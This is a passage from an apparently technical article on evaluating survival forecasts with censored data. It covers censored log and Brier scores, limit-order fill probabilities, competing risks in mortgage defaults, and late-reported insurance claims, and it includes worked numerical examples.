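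The time of a patient's event and the time they leave follow-up can be unrelated within each risk group but related in the population, and the reverse is also possible. The first case arises, for example, when high-risk patients tend both to have earlier events and to leave follow-up earlier.

Zobolas and colleagues largely settle the matter in the current version of their paper. They prove that the censored log score is strictly proper under the marginal definition too, as long as everyone would eventually have the event or everyone would eventually leave. They still find it improper when some patients would never do either. However, their formula for the expected score adds up only observed events and exits, so it omits patients who have had neither by the end. Rindt and colleagues' proof includes everyone who is event-free at c. A real study's closing date works like a fixed cut-off for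 anyone still there, so the objection disappears if the grader counts those patients too.

Zobolas and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations at each of ten sample sizes, from 10 to 10,000 patients, and their results fit this reading. Each simulation compared true and false forecasts under 1,000 randomly chosen sets of distributions. False forecasts never scored significantly better than true ones on the censored log score. On the weighted Brier score at an early deadline, they did so in 45% of simulations with 10 patients and in none with 1,000 or more.

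In simulations with a closing date, the false forecasts still got the better Brier score at a late deadline 6% of the time, even with 10,000 patients. This is probably because the late deadline was the 90th percentile of the observed times, which is the closing date itself if more than 10% of patients reach it. In that case the Brier formula leaves out every event-free patient, because it counts them only if observation continued beyond the deadline. A grader can avoid this by choosing an earlier deadline.

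The log score needs a density, but many machine-learning models produce only survival probabilities at a list of times. Graders must then estimate the density from the drop in S between neighbouring times. In one test by Zobolas and colleagues, reducing the list from 758 times to 16 improved the score of a random survival forest, a model that averages many decision trees, from 3.07 to 2.50. The ranking of the models barely changed, so the comparison is fair if every model uses the same closely spaced times. Scores also fall as censoring increases, because −ln S(c) is usually smaller than −ln f(t). A hospital with a lower average score than another therefore doesn't necessarily have better forecasts.

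### Weights that come from the forecast itself

Another approach fills in the missing event times instead of the missing exit times. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (Yanagisawa, 2023) extends the log score, the Brier score and two others to forecasts that divide time into intervals. It treats a patient who left on day 10 as a mixture of patients with later events, weighted by how likely each later time is. Yanagisawa proves that these scores are proper if the weights are correct, but the correct weights depend on the true distribution of event times, which the forecasters are trying to predict.

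One shortcut is to take the proportions from the forecast under evaluation. Jonkers and colleagues tested it with five forecasts at a time, one of which was the true one. The table shows the true forecast's rank in four settings, the last of which is a stress test they designed to expose the shortcut's weakness.

| Score | Fixed cut-off | Random exits | Exits that depend on covariates | Stress test |
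|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score, weights from the forecast | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Brier score, weights from the forecast | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Ranked probability score, weights from the forecast | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Quantile score, weights from the forecast | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Censored log score, repaired CRPS, Brier and quantile scores | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(The ranked probability score is the CRPS for forecasts in intervals.)

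In the stress test, half the events come at about time 10 and half at about time 20. Sixty percent of patients leave just before time 10, regardless of when their event would come, and the rest stay until their event happens. The false forecasts put nearly all the probability on time 20.

The true forecast gives a 50% chance of an event by time 15, so its Brier score is 0.25 for every patient, including those who left. A false forecast says the event is certain to happen at time 20. The 60% of patients who left are counted as having the event after time 15, as this forecast predicts, so they each score 0. The 20% with an observed event at time 20 also score 0. The 20% with an observed event at time 10 score 1 each, so the false forecast averages 0.20, which is better than the true forecast's 0.25.

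With the correct proportions, half of those who left would count as early events, and the false forecast would average 0.50. The repaired Brier score gives zero to patients who left before the deadline instead of filling in event times. It averages 0.10 for the true forecast and 0.20 for the false one.

Yanagisawa's scores also ranked the truth first in all four settings when Jonkers and colleagues supplied the true proportions, so the failures come from the shortcut. Weights based on exits can also be wrong, but they are the same for every forecaster. When Jonkers and colleagues deliberately used a poor model of exits, one version of the Brier score rated a nearly correct forecast slightly better than the truth (0.1273 against 0.1279). They recommend estimating the exit distribution on separate data and keeping it fixed for all forecasts.

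### Results for kidney injury

Jonkers and colleagues used the intensive-care data to compare two ways of training the same neural network. The naive version treated every exit as a kidney injury. The other version minimised a censored score, with both simulated and observed event times cut off at the patient's exit. To grade forecasts of the two signs of injury together, they used the energy score, which extends the CRPS to several event times. It has the same form as the CRPS, E|T − t| − ½ E|T − T′|, but T and t are pairs of times.

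| | Naive training | Training with a censored score |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score, both signs | 43.4 | 30.9 |
| Energy score, creatinine | 23.6 | 15.4 |
| Energy score, urine output | 33.0 | 23.8 |
| Brier score, either sign within 6 hours | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| Brier score, either sign within 12 hours | 0.045 | 0.040 |
| Brier score, either sign within 24 hours | 0.081 | 0.071 |

The energy scores improve by 28% to 35%. The Brier scores improve by about 12% at 24 hours but hardly at all at 6 hours, when few patients have left and treating exits as injuries matters less. Naive training is easy to beat because its error is so basic. Standard survival models are a harder comparison, and the censored version had better Brier scores than they did at every reported deadline.

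### Unmeasured severity and the end of follow-up

These results assume that a patient's exit from intensive care gives no information about kidney injury beyond what the predictors already show. This is doubtful. Doctors discharge recovering patients and may notice signs of recovery that the predictors miss. The sickest patients may die first, and death is a competing event because it makes a later kidney injury impossible. Jonkers and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured severity could violate the assumption. The scores would then still measure how well the model predicts what happens while patients are in intensive care, but not how well it predicts when injuries would occur if everyone stayed.

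Suppose, for example, that half the patients are at high risk, with a 40% chance of injury each day, and half are at low risk, with a 10% chance. Doctors can tell them apart, but forecasters and graders can't. After the first day, doctors discharge every low-risk patient who is still uninjured. The observed injury rate is 25% on day 1 and 40% on day 2, since only high-risk patients remain. A forecaster therefore gets the best censored log score by reporting a 55% chance of injury within two days (1 − 0.75 × 0.6), although the true chance, averaged over all patients, is 41.5%. Adding patients or recording every exit time doesn't correct this error.

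Researchers can't detect this error from the data, because nobody sees what happens to patients after they leave. Zobolas and colleagues point out that without independence, no score is proper in general. They cite guidelines under which researchers should document why each patient's follow-up ended and justify their assumptions about it. Such care seems uncommon. Lillelund and colleagues reviewed 92 survival-analysis papers from 2023 to 2025 and judged that about 72% used measures that didn't fit their stated aims, often without stating or correcting for their assumptions about censoring.

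Now suppose the risk level is in the records. Censoring is then independent, because the exit rule depends only on a known covariate, and the scores correctly grade forecasts for high-risk patients on both days. But no low-risk patient is under observation on day 2, so a forecaster who gives low-risk patients a 10% chance of injury that day gets the same score as one who gives them 90%.

A fixed cut-off sets the same limit for every case. Under random censoring, the limit is the longest follow-up possible for that kind of patient, and the data become sparse well before that limit. In the exponential example, follow-up has no fixed end, but only about 4 in 1,000 patients are still under observation on day 50, when the true forecast gives a 61% chance that the event has not yet happened.

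A model can score well on censored data even when its forecasts are much worse than the true distribution. In one simulation by Jonkers and colleagues, with ten event times per patient, their model had a censored energy score of 1.34, close to the true distribution's 1.31. When they scored the same forecasts against the full event times, which are known only in a simulation, the model scored 14.3 and the true distribution 9.5.

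## Stock orders waiting to be executed

Stock exchanges produce censored data much as hospitals do, but faster and in far larger amounts. A limit order is an instruction to buy or sell a given quantity at a stated price or better. It waits in the exchange's order book until another trader fills it by accepting the price, its owner cancels it, or the trading day ends. The event being forecast is the fill, and most orders are never filled.

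The alternative to a limit order is a market order, which trades at once at the best price available. Suppose the highest price any buyer offers for a share is $10.00 and the lowest price any seller will accept is $10.02. A buyer can pay $10.02 now, or post a limit order at $10.00 and hope to save 2 cents, but the price may rise in the meantime. If the buyer must own the share within ten seconds, and pays $10.05 on average when the limit order fails, each failure costs 3 cents compared with buying at once. Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a fill within ten seconds is above 3/(2 + 3), or 60%. *Interpretable ML for High-Frequency Execution* (Fabre and Ragel, 2023) calls the extra cost of a failed order the clean-up cost, and stresses that traders have to estimate it as well as the fill probability.

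Traders have different deadlines, so a forecast of the whole distribution of fill times is more useful than the probability of a fill by a single deadline. They can also choose the price, which affects the chance of a fill. *Optimal Order Placement under a State-Dependent Hawkes Process Limit Order Book model* (2026) estimates the chance that an order for 205 shares fills within one second at each of five price levels, and the estimate falls with every step away from the best price.

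*Deep Attentive Survival Analysis in Limit Order Books* (Arroyo, Cartea and colleagues, 2023) reports that 5.4% of orders for Apple shares at the best existing price filled, after an average of 1.3 seconds. When traders improved on the best price by two ticks (a tick is the smallest allowed price step), 36% filled, after an average of 0.2 seconds. These percentages are low because traders cancel most orders quickly, so they don't measure the chance that a patient trader's order would fill.

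Stock orders are well suited to scoring forecasts because they are similar, the exchange records them to the microsecond, and many outcomes are known within seconds. Apple shares alone averaged 405 trades a minute in October 2022. The main limit on the effective sample size is that orders posted at about the same time respond to the same price movements, so a million orders from one day provide much less information than a million independent cases.

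### Nasdaq orders and the censored log score

Arroyo and colleagues applied proper scoring rules to this problem. They studied nine Nasdaq stocks from September to December 2022, sampling 100 orders a day, and treated orders as censored if traders cancelled them or they expired at the end of the day. In their model, a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, summarises the order book over the last 50 to 1,000 trades. A second network, built so that its output can only fall over time, then turns the summary into a survival function.

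Earlier work had judged such models by how well they rank orders. The AUC (area under the curve) at a deadline is the probability that a model gives a higher fill chance to a random order that filled by then than to a random order that was still waiting. Concordance is similar and measures how often, in a pair of orders, the one with the higher predicted risk filled first. Halving all of a model's fill probabilities doesn't change its AUC, but a trader with a 60% threshold would then make different decisions. Arroyo and colleagues rejected both measures because, as Rindt and colleagues had shown, a false distribution can score better than the true one under an improper measure.

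They also rejected the weighted Brier score because its weights require a good model of cancellations, and large orders are especially prone to cancellation. They therefore used the censored log score, which is proper under independent censoring. The table gives their results for three stocks. The networks that use past trades look back over 50 trades.

| Censored log score | Apple | Amazon | Intel |
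|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, no trade history | 1.47 | 1.75 | 1.51 |
| DeepHit, an earlier survival network | 1.23 | 1.42 | 1.19 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 0.82 | 0.39 | 1.07 |
| Transformer | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.34 |

The transformer had the best score for all nine stocks. Arroyo and colleagues report its improvement over the simple network as a percentage (90% for Apple), but percentage changes in a log score depend on the unit of time. Switching from seconds to milliseconds adds ln 1000, about 6.9, to the score of every filled order and leaves the other scores unchanged. If 5.4% of orders fill, each model's average score rises by 0.37, and the 90% improvement becomes 72% with the same forecasts.

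The comparison also lacks a forecast that uses no market information. If a share p of orders fill and the average order stays under observation for m seconds, the best constant hazard is p/m, and its average censored log score is

p × (1 + ln(m/p)).

With p at 5.4%, this gives a score between 0.21 and 0.46 for any m from 1 to 100 seconds. If the sampled Apple orders filled at that rate and the scores are in seconds, the simple network and DeepHit did much worse than a single constant, so beating them proves little. The transformer's score of 0.14 is lower than the constant's, but its standard deviation is 0.19, so that advantage is uncertain.

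### Two scores that disagree on CAC 40 futures

Zhong, Bacry and colleagues (2025) compared more models on more measures in *KANFormer for Predicting Fill Probabilities via Survival Analysis in Limit Order Books*. Their data cover 300 trading days of futures on the CAC 40, an index of large French companies. They again sampled 100 orders a day and used the last six weeks for testing. Their forecasts start at a random moment while the order is at the best price, and a partial fill counts as the event.

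Their model, KANFormer, is also a transformer, with more flexible internal layers. Besides the order book, its inputs include the order's place in the queue, other traders' recent actions and statistics on how those traders usually behave. Its forecasts follow a Weibull distribution, which extends the exponential by letting the hazard rise or fall steadily with time. The table shows averages over 30 repetitions, each with a new sample of orders. Higher is better for the AUC and concordance, and random guessing scores 0.5 on both.

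| | Censored log score | Integrated Brier score | AUC | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 1.89 | 0.029 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Cox model, a standard survival regression | 1.74 | 0.027 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Arroyo and colleagues' transformer | 1.18 | 0.028 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| The same with KANFormer's extra inputs | 0.93 | 0.028 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| DeepHit | 0.56 | 0.028 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| KANFormer | 0.53 | 0.027 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

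The log scores range from 0.53 to 1.89, while the integrated Brier scores are almost identical, partly because few orders had filled by the deadlines the Brier score covers. Zhong and colleagues averaged the Brier score over deadlines from the 10th to the 50th percentile of event times, the longest of which is only 0.627 seconds. Judging from the scores, roughly 3% of orders had filled by a typical deadline in that window.

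Suppose that half the orders have a 1% chance of filling by the deadline and the other half have a 5% chance. A forecaster who knows each order's chance has an expected Brier score of 0.0287. One who gives every order 3% scores 0.0291, and one who gives every order 0% scores 0.0300, which is only 0.0013 worse than the informed forecaster.

Chance variation is larger than that. Each test set has about 3,000 orders, of which perhaps 90 fill within the window, and chance variation in the number of fills is enough to move the Brier score by about 0.003. Comparing the models order by order would remove much of this noise, but Zhong and colleagues report only each model's average and standard deviation.

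The censored log score covers the whole time that an order is under observation. Suppose two models both give an order a 3% chance of filling within 0.627 seconds, but one gives it a 20% chance of filling within a minute and the other gives it a 95% chance. If the trader cancels the order after a minute, the first model's log score is 0.22 and the second's is 3.0. Their Brier scores for the 0.627-second window can be identical, because the models disagree about what happens after it.

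The log score is also sensitive to fine timing. For an order that fills after 5 milliseconds, a forecast that spreads 3% probability evenly over 0.6 seconds has a density of 0.05 per second and a log score of 3.0. A forecast that puts 1% in the first 10 milliseconds has a density of 1 per second and a log score of 0. The two forecasts have nearly the same Brier score because their cumulative probabilities are always close. The published averages don't show which kind of error worsened the weaker models' scores most.

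### A good log score with almost random ranking

Arroyo and colleagues' transformer has a much better log score than the Cox model, yet it ranks orders no better than chance. This is possible because a model can get a good log score by getting the general distribution of fill times right, even if it gives nearly the same forecast for every order. The AUC depends only on how well the forecasts rank the orders. In the example with 1% and 5% chances, the informed forecaster has an AUC of 0.67 and the one who always forecasts 3% has 0.5, although their Brier scores differ by only 0.0004.

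The comparison was also unequal because the earlier transformer received only the order book. Giving it the extra inputs improved its log score to 0.93, but its ranking stayed close to random.

When Zhong and colleagues removed the order's place in the queue from KANFormer's inputs, its AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.57, but its log score barely changed, from 0.53 to 0.54. With none of the extra inputs, the AUC was 0.53 and the log score was still 0.54. The extra inputs therefore account for most of KANFormer's ranking ability but almost none of its lead in log score over the earlier transformer. That lead probably comes from other design choices, such as the Weibull distribution.

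The right measure depends on the decision. A trader deciding which of several waiting orders to replace needs a good ranking, which the AUC measures. A trader comparing a fill probability with a 60% threshold needs an accurate probability, so the Brier score at that trader's own deadline is more relevant. The censored log score is the best of these measures for choosing a model that people will use with many deadlines, because it tests all of the distribution that the data can reveal.

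The KANFormer experiment was repeated 30 times, but all the test sets come from the same six weeks, and 29 of the models started training from the first one's parameters. The standard deviation of 0.03 in the log score mostly reflects which orders were in the sample, so it is a poor guide to performance in another year. At deadlines of up to two minutes, most models' AUC falls towards 0.5, and the Cox model and a random forest do better than the neural networks. Individual traders couldn't run the full model, because it uses statistics on other traders that they can't see.

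### Traders cancel for a reason

Arroyo and colleagues assume that an order's fill time and cancellation time are independent. Zhong and colleagues assume this only among orders with the same inputs. But the inputs contain only information available at the time of the forecast, and traders keep watching the market afterwards. Either assumption fails if later price movements affect both the fill and the decision to cancel.

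*Fast and slow cancellations and trader behavior* describes two such motives. If the price moves away from an order, the order is less likely to fill, and the trader may cancel it to try a more competitive price. If news arrives, the trader may cancel before a better-informed trader accepts the outdated price. The two motives bias the data in opposite directions, because the first removes orders that would have waited a long time and the second removes orders that would have filled almost immediately.

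The first motive seems more common. Fong and Liu (2007) found that about 70% of order revisions gave the order higher price priority, which suggests that traders worry most about not trading at all. *Technology and liquidity provision* (Hasbrouck and Saar, 2009) found that traders in 100 Nasdaq stocks cancelled over a third of limit orders within two seconds, apparently in part to chase a moving price.

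A direct test is possible because researchers can still observe the market after a trader cancels an order, whereas a hospital can no longer observe a patient who goes home. In *Diffusive behavior and the modeling of characteristic times in limit order executions*, Eisler, Kertész and colleagues (2009) tracked the price after traders on the London Stock Exchange cancelled their orders. They assumed that each order would have filled when the price first reached its limit.

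A cancelled order's would-be fill time is always later than its cancellation, which creates a positive correlation between the two times even if they are otherwise unrelated. Eisler and colleagues therefore divided the would-be fill time by the time to cancellation. Given the shape of the distributions, this ratio should be unrelated to the cancellation time if traders cancel independently of the price. Instead, the rank correlation between the ratio and the cancellation time was −0.13 for both Shell and Vodafone, and it vanished when they shuffled the data. They estimated that this corresponds to a correlation of about −0.2 between the two times themselves, meaning that orders that would have filled later tended to be cancelled earlier.

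The data are from 2002, and Eisler and colleagues left out every order cancelled within four minutes. The test also ignores the queue at each price. Still, it supports the first motive and implies that models trained on such data will overstate the chance that an order fills if its owner leaves it in place. The censored log score rewards that error, as in the example of doctors who discharge low-risk patients early.

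### Modelling fills and cancellations together

Some researchers model both execution and cancellation. *A Competing Risk Analysis of Executions and Cancellations* (Chakrabarty, Han and colleagues, 2006) found that an order's price affects its time to execution more than its time to cancellation, while its size affects time to cancellation more. Fabre and Ragel also treat cancellation as a competing event, because a cancelled order can no longer fill. They estimate the probability that an order fills before its owner cancels it. On the Coinbase exchange, 2% of Bitcoin and Ether orders filled within one second, and 4% of orders for two French shares filled within ten seconds.

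These figures are correct without any assumption about why traders cancel, but they describe orders under traders' current cancellation habits. A buyer who plans to wait the full ten seconds needs the fill probability without cancellation, and a joint model can't estimate that from fill and cancellation times alone. To estimate it, Fabre and Ragel go back to treating cancellations as censoring, with weights that depend on how far the order is from the best price. They warn that dropping the cancelled orders would substantially overstate the fill probability.

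Researchers can also avoid cancellations by simulating orders. Arroyo and colleagues simulated one-share orders that follow the best price as it moves and are never cancelled. The transformer again had the best log scores (3.2 for Apple, against 10.6 for the simple network), so its lead doesn't depend on how traders cancel. However, Fabre and Ragel argue that real orders influence the market, which simulated ones don't, and that ignoring this influence makes fill probabilities look too high.

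A trading firm could settle the question for its own orders by experiment. It could post small real orders and cancel each at a time drawn at random in advance. Censoring would then be independent by design, and the firm could use the censored log score to grade forecasts of how long an order would take to execute if the firm never cancelled it.

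## Loan defaults and insurance claims

A lender needs the probability that a borrower will default before repaying the loan, because a borrower who repays early can no longer default. This forecast accounts for the competing event, early repayment, whereas a trader who plans to leave an order in place needs the fill probability without cancellation. On long loans, early repayment is usually far more common than default. Bhattacharya, Wilson and Soyer (2017), in *A Bayesian approach to modeling mortgage default and prepayment*, analysed 672,208 American mortgages issued in 1999. About 15 years later, borrowers had repaid 95% of them early, 3% were still running and about 1.6% had defaulted.

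### Cumulative incidence

The cumulative incidence function for event type k is the probability that an event has happened by time t and that it was of type k:

Fₖ(t) = P(T ≤ t and the event is of type k).

T is now the time of the first event, whatever its type. The cumulative incidences of all event types by time t and the survival function S(t), the probability that no event has happened by then, add up to 1.

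Take 1,000 loans. Each year, 4% of the loans still running default and 46% are repaid early, so half remain.

| Year | Running at start | Defaults | Early repayments | Running at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 40 | 460 | 500 |
| 2 | 500 | 20 | 230 | 250 |
| 3 | 250 | 10 | 115 | 125 |

Seventy loans default within three years, so the cumulative incidence of default is 7%. An analyst who treats repayment as ordinary censoring would calculate 1 − 0.96³, or 11.5%. That calculation assumes that borrowers who repaid would still have defaulted at 4% a year, like everyone else. If the pattern continued indefinitely, the cumulative incidence would level off at 8%, while the analyst's figure would climb towards 100%. For the 1999 mortgages, the same mistake would raise the figure from 1.6% to roughly 5.5% if the ratio of defaults to repayments stayed constant.

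The 4% default hazard is correct, and treating repayments as censored is a sound way to estimate it. The mistake is converting that hazard into a probability without also using the repayment hazard. The probability of a default in year 2 is the chance that the loan is still running at the end of year 1 (50%) times the default hazard (4%), which is 2%.

A grader can make the same mistake. If the grader counts repaid loans as censored, a forecast of 11.5% gets a better expected result than a forecast of 7% under both the censored log score and the weighted Brier score.

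The log score has a simple extension that avoids this. Bhattacharya and colleagues fit one hazard for default, h_D, and one for repayment, h_P, and their likelihood implies these scores:

- −ln[h_D(t) S(t)] for a default at time t
- −ln[h_P(t) S(t)] for a repayment at time t
- −ln S(c) for a loan still running when the data end at c.

This is the log score for a forecast of both what happens and when. Like the earlier version, it needs a density.

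### A proper score for competing events

*Survival Models* (Alberge, Maladière and colleagues, 2024) derives a score that needs only probabilities. The grader picks a deadline τ, and the forecaster gives a probability for each type of event happening by τ and one for no event, which must sum to 1. If every outcome were known, the grader could use the ordinary log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome.

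Some outcomes are unknown because the data end too early, so the score uses inverse-probability weighting, as for the hospital patients. G(t) is the probability that a loan's data extend beyond time t. Each loan contributes

- −ln Fₖ(τ) / G(t) if an event of type k came at a time t up to τ
- −ln S(τ) / G(τ) if the loan is still running after τ
- nothing if its data ended earlier without an event.

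A repaid loan has a known outcome, so it falls under the first line and stays in the calculation. A loan is censored only if the data end before it defaults or is repaid.

With the right weights, the expected score is again the same as if no data were missing. If the true probabilities are Fₖ\* and S\*, it equals

−[F₁\* ln F₁ + … + F_K\* ln F_K + S\* ln S],

which is lowest only when the reported probabilities equal the true ones. The score is therefore strictly proper at the chosen deadline, provided that censoring is independent given the covariates. It ignores the order of events before the deadline, so testing a whole distribution means averaging over many deadlines.

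In the example with 1,000 loans, the true three-year probabilities are 7% for default, 80.5% for repayment and 12.5% for still running. An honest forecaster has an expected score of 0.621, where lower is better, and one who raises default to 11.5% and lowers repayment to 76% has 0.632. The difference is small because defaults are rare, and the honest forecaster would need about 590 independent loans to lead by two standard errors.

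Alberge and colleagues used their score to train SurvivalBoost, a model that combines many small decision trees. Each round of training draws a random deadline for every case, so the model learns to forecast for any deadline. Their main test used records of about 470,000 breast cancer patients rather than loans. Three groups of causes of death were the competing events, and about 63% of the cases were censored. They graded the forecasts with a weighted Brier score, averaged over time, to avoid favouring a model trained on their own score.

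| Integrated Brier score | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SurvivalBoost | 0.0832 | 0.0273 | 0.0757 |
| Random survival forest | 0.0825 | 0.0295 | 0.0803 |
| SurvTRACE, a transformer | 0.0871 | 0.0287 | 0.0800 |
| Fine and Gray regression, the clinical standard | 0.1055 | 0.0281 | 0.0822 |

SurvivalBoost was best on two of the three events and a close second on the other. Memory limits restricted the random forest to 100,000 training cases, while SurvivalBoost used up to 330,000, so the comparison partly reflects the methods' memory requirements. The simplest baseline, which gives every patient the same forecast, has a published score of 0.2832 on event 2, which looks like a misplaced decimal point. If the true figure is 0.0283, the baseline beat both the random forest and SurvTRACE on that event.

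As with the stock orders, a good Brier score didn't guarantee good ranking. At the latest of three deadlines, SurvTRACE was better than SurvivalBoost at ranking patients by their risk of event 3, with a concordance of 0.72 against 0.62. In *On the calibration of survival models with competing risks*, Alberge, Haugomat and colleagues (2026) also find that recent models are poorly calibrated, meaning that their forecast probabilities don't match observed frequencies well, and that existing calibration measures don't suit competing events.

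### How credit researchers graded their models

Credit researchers were late to adopt proper scores. *Time to default in credit scoring using survival analysis* (Dirick, Claeskens and Baesens, 2016) lists nine earlier studies, each covering a single data set, and five of them used the AUC. The paper compares eight models on ten data sets from five Belgian and British financial institutions. Each set contains 7,521 to 80,641 personal or small-business loans, with terms of one to five years. Across the sets, 1.6% to 5.4% of the loans defaulted and 9% to 54% were repaid early. Seven of the eight models treated early repayment as censoring.

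Dirick and colleagues trained each model on two-thirds of the loans and tested it on the rest. The models differed little in AUC. A Cox regression with flexible curves for some of the inputs did best, but the average ranks ranged only from 2.8 to 5.6.

The second measure was the error in predicted default dates, on which average ranks ranged from 1.8 to 8. The plain Cox model won seven of eight comparisons on the four test sets with the most defaults. The other six sets had at most 166 defaults each.

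This measure separates the models better, but it isn't a proper score for the forecast distribution. It covers only the loans that defaulted, the same selection that put the pessimist ahead in the simulation of product failures. The predicted dates also depend on how likely a default is, as well as on when it would come. For each data set, Dirick and colleagues found the point on the survival curve that best matched the default dates in the training data, then used that point for every borrower in the test set. If the chosen point is a 2% probability of default, a borrower with a 4% chance of default, spread evenly over 36 months, gets a predicted date of month 18. A borrower with an 8% chance, spread the same way, gets month 9, although defaults by such borrowers would also come at month 18 on average. The measure also misses errors in the overall level of risk. If a model made every default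 probability five times too high, the chosen point would rise by the same factor and the predicted dates wouldn't change.

The third measure was the value of each loan at the end of its term. All the models came close to the observed average. The exponential model had the best average rank on this comparison (2.2), although it predicted default dates poorly, because errors on individual loans cancel out in an average. An accurate average may be enough for a lender valuing a whole portfolio, but not for one deciding which applicants to accept.

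### Brier scores for mortgages

The IFRS 9 tutorial by Botha and Verster uses a score designed for probabilities. Their data cover 90,000 South African mortgages from 2007 to 2022. A loan can recover from default and default again, so they divide each loan's history into spells, periods in which the borrower is not in default. About 19% of the spells ended in default and 47% in a competing event, nearly always early settlement.

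They compared a basic model with six inputs and an advanced one with twelve. Both estimate the probability of default in each month of a spell. The AUC, which measures only ranking, was commonly above 0.9 for both models, which they call excellent. But the time-dependent Brier score, which is Graf's weighted score calculated at each month of the spell, averaged 0.054 over time for the advanced model and 0.461 for the basic one. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the basic model did much worse than a forecaster with no information. Its 12-month default forecasts missed the observed rates by 5.1 percentage points on average, against 0.4 for the advanced model.

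Botha and Verster gave defaults ten times the weight of other observations in training, so checking the level of the forecasts is especially important here. Weighting outcomes this way makes a proper score improper. If the true monthly default probability is 0.3%, a forecast of 2.9% gets the best expected weighted log score.

The Brier scores are limited evidence of how well the advanced model would forecast over a loan's whole remaining life, because its inputs include the number of payments the borrower had missed a month earlier. Its forecast for month 60, for example, uses information from month 59, which a lender setting aside money for the loan's remaining life doesn't have. Botha and Verster note that in practice such inputs would have to be forecast too, and the lifetime forecasts would then probably score worse.

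The other limitation is that they treat early settlement as censoring. The scores therefore evaluate default probabilities for a hypothetical world without early settlement, although settlement was more than twice as common as default. They describe models with competing events as more correct but leave them to future work. They also argue that censoring is independent because the histograms of censoring times and default times look different. That comparison can't show whether censoring is independent, because two times can have similar or different distributions whether or not they are dependent.

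### Why a recession reduces the evidence

The standard errors so far assume that loans are independent, but borrowers are exposed to the same economy. In Botha and Verster's data, the default rate rose sharply around the 2008 financial crisis and moderately during the Covid-19 pandemic.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that 3% of loans default in a normal year and 9% in a recession, and that one year in six is a recession. The long-run average is 4%. If 10,000 loans were independent, chance would move a year's default rate by about 0.2 percentage points. With recessions, its standard deviation is 2.2 points. The effective number of independent loans is

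n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the defaults of any two loans in the same year. Here ρ is only 0.013, but the 10,000 loans provide as much evidence about the average default rate as 76 independent ones. A million loans would provide as much as 77.

Suppose two forecasters predict next year's defaults without knowing whether a recession is coming. One gives every loan a 3% chance of default, and the other gives the correct 4%. In a normal year, the 3% forecast has the better log score by 0.0014 per loan. On 10,000 loans, that difference is 2.8 standard errors if the grader treats the loans as independent. In a recession, the 4% forecast is better by 0.016 per loan. The correct forecast scores better on average, but in five years out of six this test is likely to find "significant" evidence against it.

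Graders should therefore average the scores within each period and then treat the periods as the sample, much as Taggart and colleagues averaged flood scores over neighbouring places. Even then, consecutive years aren't independent, because recessions often last more than a year. A data set that covers 2007 to 2022 contains only two major shocks, however many mortgages it includes. The same problem affects AI milestones that depend on shared progress.

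### Claims that nobody has reported yet

In all of these examples, the grader knows that the unfinished cases exist. A lender has a record of each running loan, but an insurer has no record of an accident that a customer hasn't reported, even though the insurer may already owe money for it. Insurers call these claims "incurred but not reported".

Statisticians call this problem truncation. A censored case contributes −ln S(c) to the log score, but a truncated case contributes nothing because the grader doesn't know it exists. Reports of AI incidents also arrive late, so recent counts are incomplete.

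Suppose that 100 insured accidents happen in each of January, February and March. Customers report 60% in the same month, 30% one month later and 10% two months later. At the end of March, the insurer has these reports:

| Accident month | No delay | One month | Two months | Not yet reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| February | 60 | 30 | – | 10 |
| March | 60 | – | – | 40 |

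Of the 250 reported claims, 72% had no delay and only 4% took two months. An insurer that relied on these percentages would think customers report faster than they do and would set aside too little money.

*A Machine Learning Approach Based on Survival Analysis for IBNR Frequencies* (Hiabu, Hofman and Pittarello, 2023) solves this by running time backwards, from the longest possible delay down to zero. An accident that happened 30 days before the cut-off can be in the data only if its delay was at most 30 days, so it enters the calculation when the countdown reaches 30. Survival analysis has standard methods for cases that enter late.

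On this clock, the hazard is the probability that a claim has a delay of exactly j months, given that its delay is at most j. Only January's accidents are old enough to show a two-month delay, and 10 of those 100 claims had one, so the hazard at two months is 10%. Accidents from both January and February are old enough to show a one-month delay. Of their 180 claims with delays of at most one month, 60 took exactly one month, so the hazard at one month is one-third. The share reported within one month is then 1 − 0.1, or 90%, and the share reported at once is 0.9 × ⅔, or 60%, both of which are correct.

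Insurers usually express the same information as development factors, which show how much the number of reported claims grows from one period to the next. In the example, the factors are 90/60 = 1.5 and 100/90 = 1.11. Multiplying March's 60 reports by both factors gives an estimate of 100 accidents, of which 40 are still unreported. This method, called the chain ladder, is standard in the industry and assumes that the factors are the same for every accident month.

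Hiabu and colleagues let the factors vary with the accident date and the type of claim. They model the reversed hazard as a baseline that depends on the delay, multiplied by a risk score for the claim, and estimate the score with a Cox regression, a neural network or boosted trees. They then convert the estimated hazard α for a period of length δ into a development factor:

(2 + δα) / (2 − δα).

Here δα is the number of new reports divided by the average of the counts before and after them. For the first factor in the example, δα is 30/75 = 0.4, which gives 2.4/1.6 = 1.5.

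### Scoring the unseen claims

To test the models, Hiabu and colleagues waited for the late reports to arrive. Their main criterion was the CRPS, averaged over the claims that customers reported after the cut-off. They added up the usual penalties period by period, counting half of each for the period of the report itself. The forecast covers all delays from zero upwards. (The printed survival function multiplies development factors from the first period onwards, which makes sense only if the periods run on the reversed clock.)

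These claims are a biased sample because it includes only late claims. In the example, 30 of March's 40 unseen claims have a delay of one month and 10 have a delay of two. The true distribution (60%, 30% and 10%) has an average CRPS of 0.57 months on them, while a false forecast of 20%, 50% and 30% gets a better score of 0.23. Yet the false forecast implies that March's 60 reports are only a fifth of the total, so it predicts 240 unreported claims instead of 40.

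The grader can fix this by conditioning each forecast on what they already know. An unseen March claim has a delay of at least one month, so the grader should remove the probability of no delay and scale up the rest. The true forecast becomes 75% and 25% and scores 0.188, while the false one becomes 62.5% and 37.5% and scores 0.203. As before, conditioning discards part of the forecast, here the number of claims still to come, so the grader has to score that number separately.

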